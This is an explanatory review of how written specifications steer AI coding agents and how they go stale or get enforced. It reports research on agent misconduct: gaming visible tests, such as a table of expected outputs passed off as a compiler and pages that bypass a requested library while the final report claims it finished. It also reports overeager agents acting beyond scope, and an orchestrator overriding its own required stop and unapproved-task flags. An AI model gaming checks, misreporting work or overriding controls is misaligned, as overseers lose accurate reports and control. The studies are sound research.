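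Even one extra rule can cause trouble if it conflicts with the request. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B on 424 Python tasks involving risky operations. The request stayed the same while the standing instructions varied from basic rules on style and output to explicit guidance on secure coding.

In 15 of the tasks, the request explicitly required an unsafe construct, and the team checked whether the code removed or changed it. One such change replaced `eval()`, which runs any text as code, with a safer way to evaluate expressions. GPT-4o departed from the request in 3 of the 15 tasks (20%) with the basic instructions and in 9 or 10 (60–67%) with security guidance. Llama's count rose from 1 to 3 or 4.

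Security improved less than these changes might suggest. Two scanning tools flagged 76.3% of GPT-4o's programs under the basic instructions and 72.0% under the strictest guidance, although the share of findings rated high severity fell from 20.8% to 13.6%.

More detail doesn't seem to have caused the departures. GPT-4o departed from 9 tasks when the guidance named three security standards, and from 10 when it omitted the names but kept the general instruction. A conflict between instructions is a better explanation. The security prompts also described each request as "a vulnerable coding task", which could reasonably be read as an instruction to remove the vulnerability.

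Both models date from 2024, and the audit covered one response per task and prompt. Saebo and colleagues found that the problem persists in some newer models, but the 60–67% figure may not hold for them. A developer who needs an unsafe construct for a test can reduce the ambiguity by stating the exception beside the general security rule.

### The case for stating only behaviour

Monperrus argues for short specifications that describe what a program does and leave out how it works. His evidence is that Claude Code built an agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another working agent from the same text. He concludes that the specification is the lasting product, and that developers can regenerate the code when they need to.

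He recommends keeping a specification below 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, so that one person can review all of it. A sentence that names a data structure, library or language feature is probably too low-level. He also proposes checking whether the specification describes each tool call, interface call and error condition in the generated code.

The experiment shows that a short behavioural text can be enough for a small program. But Monperrus checked both agents by hand, and earlier or smaller models failed. The prompt also required a single Python file, which is a structural constraint, and a one-file program has few of the problems of making modules fit together. Monperrus cites the specification for a system called Attractor, about 34,900 words long, as evidence that much longer specifications can also work.

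Dente and colleagues' results partly support leaving out structure, since agents did best with a description of the interface alone. But that description was quite specific, so the results support detail about behaviour more than brevity. The skeletons that helped in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments supplied a design known to work, whereas the requirements in *Constraint decay* often gave the agent another component to build.

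For the rate limiter, some structural statements can become behavioural ones. A better module-level text would replace the line about process memory, which fails on two servers, and settle some of the cases that Witchel's agents got wrong:

> Each client has one limit across all servers. A request with a cost of zero or less is an error and leaves the balance unchanged. If a request costs more than the capacity, the response says that retrying will never succeed.

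This wording names no data structure or library, so the agent can choose any storage that meets the requirement in the first sentence. But a program's outputs don't show whether it uses third-party packages, so a ban on them has to remain a structural rule.

Monperrus' checklist might also miss the zero-cost case. The checklist starts from conditions in the generated code, and code that treats zero like any other cost has no condition for it. Finding that gap requires a list of possible inputs, including ones the code doesn't check for.

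### When two implementations agree

Monperrus also suggests testing whether a specification is clear enough by giving it to two engineers or two independent models and comparing the visible behavior of their programs. Any difference reveals a decision that the text left open. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both implementers may have made the same guess.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studies how often a model repeats the same guess. Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs per task from each of three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on the test inputs. If all the programs fall into one group, they call the result semantic collapse. If those programs are also wrong, they call it detrimental semantic collapse.

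One task was to find the maximum value in a list containing integers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the hidden tests required the largest integer. Ten identical answers would not reveal that the request could be read another way.

The team also used versions of the MBPP benchmark that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. All ten programs agreed on 50.3% to 73.0% of these tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. They agreed on a wrong answer in 23% to 55% of them, compared with 10% to 16% of the original tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, flawed descriptions barely changed this rate, so difficulty probably explains most of the wrong agreement there.

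Two samples are especially weak evidence. Suppose a model chooses one reading 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Two programs will agree with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

so the comparison will miss the ambiguity more often than not. More samples help slowly. If the chance of a different reading is *ε*, then *k* programs all follow the usual reading with probability (1 − *ε*)^*k*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest *ε* that the agreement leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

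*ε* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

This is 78% for two programs, 26% for ten and 1% for 300. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about a dollar per task. These tasks are very short functions, and whole repositories would cost far more.

Asking questions wherever the samples disagreed raised GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate on ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% it scored on the original descriptions. The questions did not cover wrong readings that all the samples shared.

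These experiments compared repeated answers from a single model, so they don't directly test Monperrus' proposal to use independent implementers. Different models could make different guesses. But Witchel's six agents, which included models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all allowed a zero-cost request, so comparing any two of them would not have exposed that gap.

Five of the six accepted a cost of −1. Only five of the 15 possible pairs include the exception, so a randomly chosen pair would reveal the problem one time in three, and only if someone thought to try a negative cost. The test is useful for finding ambiguity, but agreement doesn't prove that a specification is complete.

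### Writing a detail or repairing a wrong guess

According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the right amount of detail is the amount that minimizes total effort, and it lies somewhere between a vague prompt and a complete specification. A vague prompt is quick to write, but someone then has to review the result, explain what was missing and check the next attempt. A complete specification takes more work at the start, including a review of the specification itself. The article offers no measurements.

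The same reasoning can apply to each line. Let *w* be the time needed to write and review it, and *c* the time needed to find and repair a wrong guess. If *p* is the chance of a wrong guess without the line and *q* the chance with it, the line saves time when

*w* < (*p* − *q*) × *c*.

The chance *q* isn't zero, because an agent can ignore the line. Suppose the zero-cost rule takes five minutes to write and reduces the chance of an error from 90% to 10%, and that a repair takes an hour. The expected saving is 0.8 × 60 = 48 minutes, so the rule is worth writing. A line that fixes the names of internal variables might also take five minutes to write but reduce the chance of a half-hour repair only from 10% to 5%, for an expected saving of 1.5 minutes. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores any effect the extra line has on whether the agent follows the others.

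Repairs can be hard, since agents in Feng and colleagues' benchmark rarely fixed a failed stage completely within two revisions. They may also get harder with each iteration that builds on a wrong guess.

The O'Reilly article suggests specifying more when work is predictable, such as data transformations, or when one agent builds on another's output. For exploratory work, it recommends stating limits and required evidence rather than a fixed result. It also suggests having a second agent look for ways to meet the written criteria while violating their intent. This can expose a gap that comparing two programs would miss because every implementation would fill it in the same way.

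The value of a line in the specification also changes as the program changes. On one server with a steady clock, a rule for calls whose `now` is earlier than the previous call's may not be worth writing. If two servers share the balances and their clocks differ by two seconds, such calls can occur. The refill formula would then subtract tokens and could reject a client that was within its limit, so the developer should add the rule when adding the second server.

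## How do a specification and its code stay in step?

A line in a specification can be correct when somebody writes it and wrong after the next edit. A small fix to the code can make it diverge from the specification, and later edits can spread or hide the divergence.

### How one limit becomes two

Suppose the rate limiter's file-level text allows each client 60 requests a minute on every public endpoint, and the code does the same. Three edits follow:

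1. A large customer complains, so a developer asks the agent to raise the limit to 100. The agent changes the number in the code and in its test, but nobody changes the specification.
2. A month later, another developer asks for an upload endpoint. In a new session, the agent reads the specification and gives the endpoint a limit of 60.
3. Someone notices the mismatch and asks an agent to bring the specification up to date. The agent reads the code and writes that uploads have a limit of 60 requests a minute and all other endpoints have a limit of 100.

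The text and the code now agree and every test passes, but nobody decided that uploads should have a lower limit. Comparing the text with the code would have exposed a problem after the first or second edit, but not after the third, because by then the agent had written the accidental limit into the text as a requirement.

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google, who collected the 470,795 specification files, interviewed 21 practitioners and heard about two kinds of divergence. Eight described implementation drift, in which the agent departs from the specification while building from it. Seven described spec decay, in which the code changes and the specification goes stale. The same mismatch can result from either, and comparing the two files doesn't reveal which one happened. Suppose the specification sets a session to expire after 30 minutes, but the code sets it to 60. This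 is implementation drift if the agent built it that way, and spec decay if the team later decided on 60 and didn't update the specification.

Some experimental evidence suggests that outdated text steers later edits. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents worked with instruction files that contained an outdated line. They always used an outdated test command, and mostly followed an outdated procedure when the bug report named only the general area of the fault. They never went to an outdated code location, because they had already found the right file within two calls. An outdated line seems to matter when the task leads the agent to it and nothing else offers a starting point.

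The agents used the stale path in 133 runs, but they cited the instruction file before first acting on that path in only 2 of them. A developer reading the log would have had trouble tracing the mistake to the file.

Agents can overcome mismatches between documentation and code, according to research cited in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026), but their success depends on the model, the task and the feedback they receive. They probably get too little feedback when a specification of behaviour is wrong. An outdated command will often fail when the agent runs it, but an endpoint with the wrong limit runs without any error.

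### How often developers update specifications

Agarwal and colleagues examined 266 active repositories containing 36,890 specification files, 81.5% of which have a single recorded commit. Many of the files are records of finished changes, which nobody needs to update, so the high percentage doesn't necessarily mean widespread neglect.

OpenSpec, the tool behind 78.4% of the files, separates the two purposes. It keeps one capability specification for each part of the system, which developers revise as the system changes, and writes a new record for every change. The right-hand column below comes from a language model's reading of a sample of the files:

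| OpenSpec document | One recorded commit | At least a section of implementation detail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability specification | 47.4% | 75% |
| Record of an open change | 84.2% | 55% |
| Record of an archived change | 95.4% | 40% |

Slightly under half of the capability specifications have no recorded revision, while 30.2% have three or more commits. The commit histories don't follow files that move to a new path, so some revisions are missing. Commit counts also don't measure decay, because a specification with one commit may still be accurate if the behaviour hasn't changed, and ten commits may have only corrected spelling. Measuring decay would require checking whether the behaviour changed while the text stayed the same.

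The team also collected 5,979 pull requests that changed a specification, and 81.2% of them changed code as well. Because this collection excludes fixes that changed only the code, like the first edit to the rate limiter, it doesn't show whether developers usually update the two together.

The interviews suggest that such fixes are common. Developers often skipped the specification for bugs, small tasks and emergencies. One said that an urgent fix to a live system leaves no time for the whole process. The files are consistent with this, since an estimated 82.0% describe new features and 16.5% describe bug fixes, with some describing both. Many teams therefore write a specification when they build a feature but not when they later fix it.

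### Why implementation detail goes stale

Of the specifications that contain implementation detail, 75% name things such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. These can change whenever somebody reorganises the code, even if the program behaves the same. When the rate limiter's balances move from process memory to a shared database, a sentence saying they are kept in process memory becomes false, but "each client has one limit across all servers" remains true.

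Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a specification with more implementation detail goes out of date sooner. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the files' contents and didn't measure how quickly any file became inaccurate. If they are right, OpenSpec's files have the detail in the wrong place, because the capability specifications contain the most detail and have to stay current.

Leaving out implementation detail also causes problems. Interviewees added it where they didn't trust the agent to choose well, or where the agent lacked information, such as the error codes of an internal service. The team suggests keeping the required behaviour in the lasting document and marking the implementation sections as applying only to one change. An agent building the shared database would then have the design it needs, and an agent working on the limiter a year later wouldn't treat that design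 as a current rule.

### When people compare the text with the code

Interviewees mostly described checks at the end of a change. OpenSpec, for instance, has a command that compares the new code with the specification for that change. OpenSpec also merges the change into the capability specification before archiving it. These checks can catch implementation drift, but they do much less to prevent decay, which often affects a specification that nobody was working on. One interviewee pointed out that a small change "might be related to 10 other features".

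Developers who wanted to find later mismatches between specification and code built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent or end-to-end tests that run after every change. These checks took effort to build and weren't always reliable. One tool maker said a verification command worked about half the time. An agent comparing a specification with code can also accept a mismatch if the specification is ambiguous enough to allow it.

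When a check finds a mismatch, it can't determine whether the specification or the code is wrong, so a person has to decide. That person needs to know what the specification contains, and many don't. Seven interviewees read their specifications in full, seven read them partially or skimmed them, and five left the review mainly to agents. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines of a specification. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and a check will then find no mismatch.

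### Auditing a specification before coding: the 189-file case

Before it writes any code, an agent can also check whether the specification correctly describes the existing program. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports doing this on a 717,725-line program that he wrote and maintains alone. The program is a coding agent that his company distributes, and he used it, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to change its own code.

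Closing a panel in the program used to stop the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, and the panel to show the live output again when the user reopened it. Much of the code depended on the panel staying open for the whole request, so the change affected memory, caching and the order of events in many files.

The work went through these stages:

1. The agent wrote a specification covering 110 files.
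2. In 14 refinement cycles, each a new session, it compared the specification with the source code and corrected the text. It made about 85 corrections, and the scope grew to 160 files. The last cycle found nothing, so Abenhaïm froze the specification.
3. The agent wrote the code in about two hours and 20 minutes, then fixed compilation and test errors in a separate session.
4. In 17 verification cycles, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections to the code. Abenhaïm stopped after two cycles in a row found nothing.

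The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. No person reviewed the code. Abenhaïm first ran the program after the last verification cycle and observed no bugs then or in roughly thirty later sessions.

The growth in scope is the most useful result. The first specification missed at least 50 files that the agent later judged relevant, and the work then spread to at least 29 more. An agent coding from that first draft would probably have had to discover these dependencies while editing. Although the specification was heavily checked, the agent's first implementation didn't conform to it, as the 116 later corrections show.

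The number of corrections didn't fall steadily. Refinement cycle 4 made four corrections, but cycle 10 made 11. Verification cycle 5 made two, but cycle 8 made 13. One cycle with no findings is therefore weak evidence that the work is finished, yet refinement stopped after just one. The total of 85 corrections is approximate because Abenhaïm lost the records of five cycles and counted each as five corrections.

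The task had no independent way to tell whether the new behaviour was correct (a test oracle). A cycle with no findings therefore shows only that the agent saw no difference between the code and a specification it had written itself. If the specification was wrong about what should happen when a panel reopens, the code could match it exactly and still be wrong. The existing tests found no damage to old features, but they predated the new behaviour and so did not check it.

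The thirty sessions provide a little independent evidence. If the sessions were independent of one another, thirty without a bug would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a bug rate above 9.5% of sessions. This also assumes that Abenhaïm would have noticed every bug. He acknowledges that he designed the tool, did the work and reported the result, and that he had no control condition. He has published over 1,500 pages of session logs and specification, but the program's code is closed, so nobody else can repeat the work on it.

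A single success like this can show that a method is possible, but not how often it works or whether fewer cycles, a shorter specification or a different agent would have done as well. It also covers only one large change, made from a frozen specification, so it isn't evidence about keeping a specification current over many changes. After the release, Abenhaïm revised one interface decision by changing a single source file and its tests. If the frozen specification described the old interface, it is now out of date.

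### Blocking a merge when text and code disagree

Most teams rely on somebody remembering to update the specification. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes making the update a condition of merging a change. In this system, each component of the program has one specification file, which contains a contract that other components may rely on and a design that only the component's parent and implementer may read. The files form a graph in which an ownership link connects a component to its parent, the larger part it belongs to, and a dependency link allows one component to use another's contract.

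The ownership links also determine what the agent reads. For a component *N*, the context contains:

Context(*N*) = rules for the whole system + contracts on the path from the root to *N* + *N*'s full specification + contracts of *N*'s direct dependencies + *N*'s own code

An agent editing the rate limiter would get the system's general rules, the contract of the service that owns the limiter, and the limiter's specification and code. If the limiter used a shared database component, the agent would get that component's contract but not its code. It wouldn't see the upload endpoint. If something the agent needs is missing, the developer is supposed to correct the graph instead of letting the agent search the repository.

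Before a merge, a program with no language model in it compares the graph in the specifications with the imports in the code. It blocks the merge if a file has no owner, if one component uses another without declaring it, or if code bypasses a contract to reach another component's internals. If a contract specifies behaviour that no test covers, the program only gives a warning.

Grabowski says the result is that "spec and code are always aligned, or the commit does not land", but the checks don't guarantee this. When the agent raises the rate limit from 60 to 100, no imports change, so the comparison detects no divergence. The newer version in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) adds a stricter rule that a component can count as verified only if the tests for its acceptance criteria have passed. But the agent also changed the test to 100, so the test would still pass. The engine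 can reliably block structural divergence, but it can block behavioural divergence only if some test still enforces the old behaviour.

The engine does better with the third edit, in which the agent rewrites the specification to match the code. It compares each specification with the last accepted version. A change to the contract of the whole system stays pending until a person accepts it. So does a change to a promise that another component uses, though the developer can let a reviewing model accept some of these. The developer would see the old limit beside the two new ones and could ask who chose 60 for uploads. A change to only a component's acceptance criteria would get less scrutiny, because the engine accepts such changes automatically if its other checks pass and lists them for a person to read afterwards.

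This caution also produces false alarms. The engine can't detect whether a new sentence means the same as the old one, so it flagged a shortened specification as a breaking change even though the shorter text kept every promised operation. If this happens often, developers may start approving changes without reading them.

Nobody seems to have evaluated whether the engine reduces divergence. The original paper has only a worked example about an online shop. In the second paper, Grabowski built a number-guessing game three times, once by hand with a model's help and twice with agents running largely on their own, but never without the engine for comparison. In the first build, all 43 tests and all the engine's checks passed, yet a reviewing model found three gaps between the game and its stated goal. For example, the goal prohibited using the network, but no test would have failed if the game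 had used it. This supports Grabowski's warning that passing the checks doesn't mean the goal is met, but the example can't show what happens to a large program over months of edits.

### Keeping specifications or deleting them

A team that finds it difficult to keep text and code in step could keep fewer texts. Developers disagree about whether to keep a specification after the change it was written for. Of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, ten kept a living specification, six kept a growing record of changes, and three discarded specifications after implementation.

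The case for keeping specifications is that code doesn't record what people intended. Microsoft (2025) recommends living documents that evolve alongside the code, because they help developers think through edge cases, coordinate teams and bring in new people. They also give agents shared context. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), spec-driven systems share the premise that intent in natural language should become a lasting document that people and agents both work from. Without one, an agent in a new session has to infer the requirements from the code, which may contain mistakes.

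Eisele, in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, argues for deleting most of the text once the change ships. He calls the temporary document a change brief. It states the intended outcome, the limits of the change, the open questions and the tests that would justify accepting it. Anything that must last then moves into a form that software teams already maintain:

| Lasting fact | Where Eisele would keep it |
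|---|---|
| The shape of an interface | Schemas, types and compatibility tests |
| Conditions that data must satisfy | Types, database constraints and validation |
| Boundaries between modules | Dependency rules and architecture tests |
| Reasons that no code or test can express | A few short decision records |

His main argument is that a failed schema check forces somebody to respond, whereas an outdated paragraph can stay in a folder for years. Old text also takes up space in the context window and competes with rules that still apply. In Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026), he nonetheless argues against skipping specifications.

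Deleting the specification would have prevented the error in the second edit to the rate limiter. With no outdated text to read, the agent would probably have copied the limit of 100 from the existing endpoints. But without a specification, a later agent can't tell a deliberate choice from an accident. If the upload limit had reached the code some other way, that agent would find 60 in both the code and a test, and nothing to show that the number was an accident. Eisele acknowledges this problem in old applications, where a defect can survive so long that it looks intentional and an agent copies it into the new version.

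The two positions are closer than they seem, because Eisele would keep decision records and Agarwal and colleagues would keep implementation detail out of living specifications. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest moving old change records into version control history as a compromise. In OpenSpec repositories, archived changes outnumber capability specifications by 19,067 to 6,644, and an agent that searches the files may find requirements that no longer apply. Moving the records would keep them away from agents, but developers would also be less likely to read them.

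The remaining disagreement is mostly about upkeep. A current specification gives the agent information that the code lacks, but a stale one can mislead it, so whether to keep a specification depends on whether somebody will maintain it. Neither side has measured this. An experiment could run the same series of edits on the same repositories with the specification kept current, left to go stale, or deleted, and count the wrong edits and hours of maintenance in each case.

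Until then, a team can decide line by line. It can make the limit of 100 a configuration value with a test, and use a dependency rule to enforce the ban on third-party packages. If the team wants a lower limit for uploads, the reason belongs in a short decision record, with the name of someone who can say when it no longer applies.

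## What can a written specification not enforce?

An agent can violate a specification it has read, but a check that runs outside the model, such as a script that scans a file's import lines, can block an edit that breaks the rule.

A team can back up a specification in several ways, listed here from the easiest to bypass to the hardest:

| Means of control | What it can catch in the rate limiter | What it can miss |
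|---|---|---|
| Prose alone | Nothing, though it makes mistakes less likely | Any line the agent doesn't follow |
| Review by another model | An unrequested move to a new database | Faults the reviewer overlooks or nobody acts on |
| Tests | A zero-cost request that succeeds | Inputs nobody tested, and how the code is organised |
| Machine-checked contract | Any sequence of calls that pushes a balance above capacity | A requirement the contract leaves out or gets wrong |
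| File permissions | Any edit to a protected file | A wrong edit to a file the agent may change |

Prose can express almost any requirement, and stricter controls don't cover more of the specification than prose does. File permissions, for example, can't enforce a limit of 60 requests rather than 100.

### Stating the scope in words

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains junk files, project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. The agent should delete only the junk. An action counts as overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data and the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly. They classified actions by applying fixed rules to logs and snapshots of the files.

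In a pilot with 76 scenarios, Claude Code received each request with and without a block of text stating what the user had authorised. These are the shares of runs with an overeager action:

| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the scope clearly helped in the pilot, but Qu and colleagues had chosen its scenarios by hand. In a broader set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the traps, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The benefit of stating the scope seems to depend heavily on the task.

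### Controls that the agent carries out itself

A team can respond to imperfect compliance by adding approvals, reviews and checks. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a workflow for Claude Code that has all three, but almost every control in it is an instruction to the model it is meant to constrain.

The work goes through a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user approves each document before the next stage. A separate instance of the model reviews each document against a fixed list of possible defects. The main agent, the orchestrator, then gives each task to a new executor agent, along with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares an inventory of the project folder with one from the start of the round. It must stop if it finds any undeclared change.

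Abdo and Brom used the workflow for nine pieces of work in seven projects. Four produced software, and the other five produced books, a research dossier or a research paper. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks, but two pieces of work were interrupted and two were still in progress, so this isn't a success rate.

The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 inventory checks:

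| Origin of the change | Checks |
|---|---|
| A cloud-synchronisation program | 6 |
| The orchestrator, apparently at the authors' request or with their permission | 3 |
| A verification command that rebuilt undeclared files | 1 |
| The executor, which ran a syntax check on its own initiative | 1 |

The rule required a stop in all 11 cases, but the check stopped the work in only four, including the executor's case. In another case, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log. Even so, the next block was checked four minutes later without any message from the authors.

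The reviewer could not stop the work either. It once reported that nobody had approved four new tasks. The orchestrator edited the tasks and dispatched them within two minutes, and the authors later ordered it to undo the result. Across the projects with surviving reports, the reviewer found a blocking problem in 15 of 20 documents at the first review, but nobody independently checked how many of these problems were real.

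The executor mostly kept to its listed files, but without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the list was the reason. The authors designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed the logs. The check also ignores files outside the project folder and can miss a second change to a file that an earlier task declared.

Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the inventory check and impose the stop, though they haven't tested this. They cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues (2026) in which loops exceeded limits that were stated only in the prompt. One loop reached 67 iterations despite a limit of 30.

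### When all the visible tests pass

Tests are a firmer control than review because a failed test doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But they check only a sample of the program's behaviour. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a good result on one sample predicts a good result on another.

Each of the benchmark's 30 tasks asks an agent to build a whole program from a written specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agent can run visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features without adding any requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

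The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_hidden.

The team ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode about 2,000 times in total. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap (Δ) of 65 points. The agent that built it had written a separate handler for each kind of query, and the handlers didn't share the information that a combined query needs.

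The gap was larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. From the smallest task to the largest, this trend amounts to

27 × log₁₀(110,000 / 1,500) ≈ 50 points.

The paper's abstract gives 28 points per tenfold increase without saying that the figure describes the worst runs. Size is also a rough guide, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

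Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap, after reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving the goal. In their most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler but instead produced a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program around the agent discarded it because its visible score was lower.

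Such exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from unhandled edge cases, and hidden tests that combine features may be harder to pass. An agent can therefore have a large Δ without trying to cheat. A program that fails every test has a Δ of zero, so a small Δ doesn't show that the program is good.

### More tests and more rounds

Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9 but increased the gap on the C compiler by 25. More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap either.

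The paper's appendix reports an earlier experiment by the same team in which models repeatedly tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible score measured that code alone, and the hidden score measured a full training run that used it. The gap between the success rates on the two scores grew from 26.4 points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100. This is among the more direct evidence on repeated edits, though the goal stayed fixed.

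Asking the model to review its history whenever the visible score improved had mixed results. The share of attempts with a visible gain but no real gain fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Tests can also miss an entire kind of requirement. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, all of them valid, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all the additional failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two.

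Tests that an agent writes for itself can be even weaker. *TDD inside the agent loop* describes a session in which the tests compared the program's output with itself, so they would have passed whatever the program did.

### A perfect score without the requested library

In *Building to the Test* (2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz asked agents to rebuild a data table, written for the React web framework, as a library for another framework, Angular. The working original served as the specification, so the required behaviour was unambiguous. The written task also asked for reusable building blocks rather than a single demonstration program, but the tests checked only the library's behaviour.

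The experiment consisted of 18 runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the 222 tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not the source code. Six of these 12 runs had a cautious prompt, which described the tests as a development aid and not the goal, and the other six had a looser prompt.

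The tests needed a running program, so they used a demonstration page that was supposed to call the library. Ma and colleagues checked whether it did so for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. With three runs per row, each row of this table covers 12 such parts:

| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165–189 | 0 |
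| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cautious prompt | 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Looser prompt | 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148–173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Cautious prompt | 161–222 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Looser prompt | 221–222 | 10 |

Eleven runs passed at least 221 tests, but only four of them used the library for all four parts. In the other seven, the agent wrote some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page. Of the 20 parts that bypassed the library, 12 had working library code that the page never called, and the other eight had none. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent's final report listed the library's components as finished. In the GPT-5.5 run that passed only 161 tests, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them.

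Hiding the tests' source prevented agents from copying the expected answers, but the tests still didn't cover the whole request, because they didn't check where the code was. They did improve behaviour, since the agents without them delivered real but incomplete libraries.

Ma and colleagues ran such a check by replacing library functions with empty ones. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, which proved that the page didn't use the library. In a Claude run, 12 of the 29 failed. A team could run this check automatically and block the merge if no test fails. The experiment covers one component and two agents, so it shows that a perfect score is possible when a deliverable is missing, but not how often this happens.

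### What a proof leaves open

Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof can cover every input. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains the usual notation, {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if the precondition *P* holds before code *C* runs, the postcondition *Q* holds afterwards. For example, {*x* > 0} *y* := *x* + 1 {*y* > 1} is true for every positive *x*. Proofs about separate functions can combine into a proof about the whole program if each function's postcondition guarantees the next one's precondition.

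For the rate limiter, let *b* be the balance before a call, *b*′ the balance after it and *C* the capacity. A simple contract is

{0 ≤ *b* ≤ *C*} `allow` {0 ≤ *b*′ ≤ *C*}.

A verifier, a program that checks proofs that code satisfies its contract, would reject the four builds from Witchel's slides in which a cost of −1 raised the balance above capacity, even if nobody thought to test a negative cost. But a rate limiter that refuses every request and never changes the balance also satisfies the contract. A longer contract could specify when the limiter must allow a request, but if it includes the wrong refill rate, the proof will only show that the code uses that wrong rate.

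*Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that verifiers can check a specification but can't supply one, which leaves open whether the specification captures what the user wanted. Paltenghi and Chandra cite work by Misu and colleagues (2026) showing that specifications accepted by the verifier for Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, are often wrong about the program's meaning. According to *agentic testing*, agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties.

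One cause is that a model may derive the contract from the same code the contract is supposed to check. Ding and colleagues give an example from the C compiler that Zhao and colleagues examined. A function that recognises C's reserved words first checks whether a word begins with one of 16 permitted characters. The list is incomplete, so the function rejects the valid word `nullptr`. When Claude Code wrote a specification from this function, it included the 16-character rule as a requirement, so the faulty code met the specification.

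FM-Agent instead works out what a function should do mainly from the code that calls it, which produced a specification without the false rule. The system reported 522 new bugs in programs that their developers had already tested. It doesn't produce machine-checked proofs, because it uses a language model to reason about the code and then runs tests to confirm suspected bugs. If a function and the code that calls it share a mistake, the specification could repeat it.

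Developers can also test the specification itself. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026), a model revises a formal specification until it agrees with a set of tests. The expected answers for those tests come from an existing reference program, which a developer building something new won't have.

Even a verified program can need ordinary testing. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes random tests that found defects in a verified compiler. The tests covered the parser and the formal definition of what programs in the language mean. A proof that relies on such a definition can't show that the definition is correct.

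Tests generated from a correct contract can also miss violations of it. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026), agents at Google wrote contracts in structured prose and then generated tests from them, using code from 90 past bug fixes. The agents saw only the corrected code, and the researchers then ran the tests on the faulty version. The tests found the bug in 54.9% of cases when the contract described the behaviour that the bug violated, and in 19.4% when it didn't. Some of this difference may arise because bugs that are easy to describe are also easy to test for.

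### Permissions and approvals

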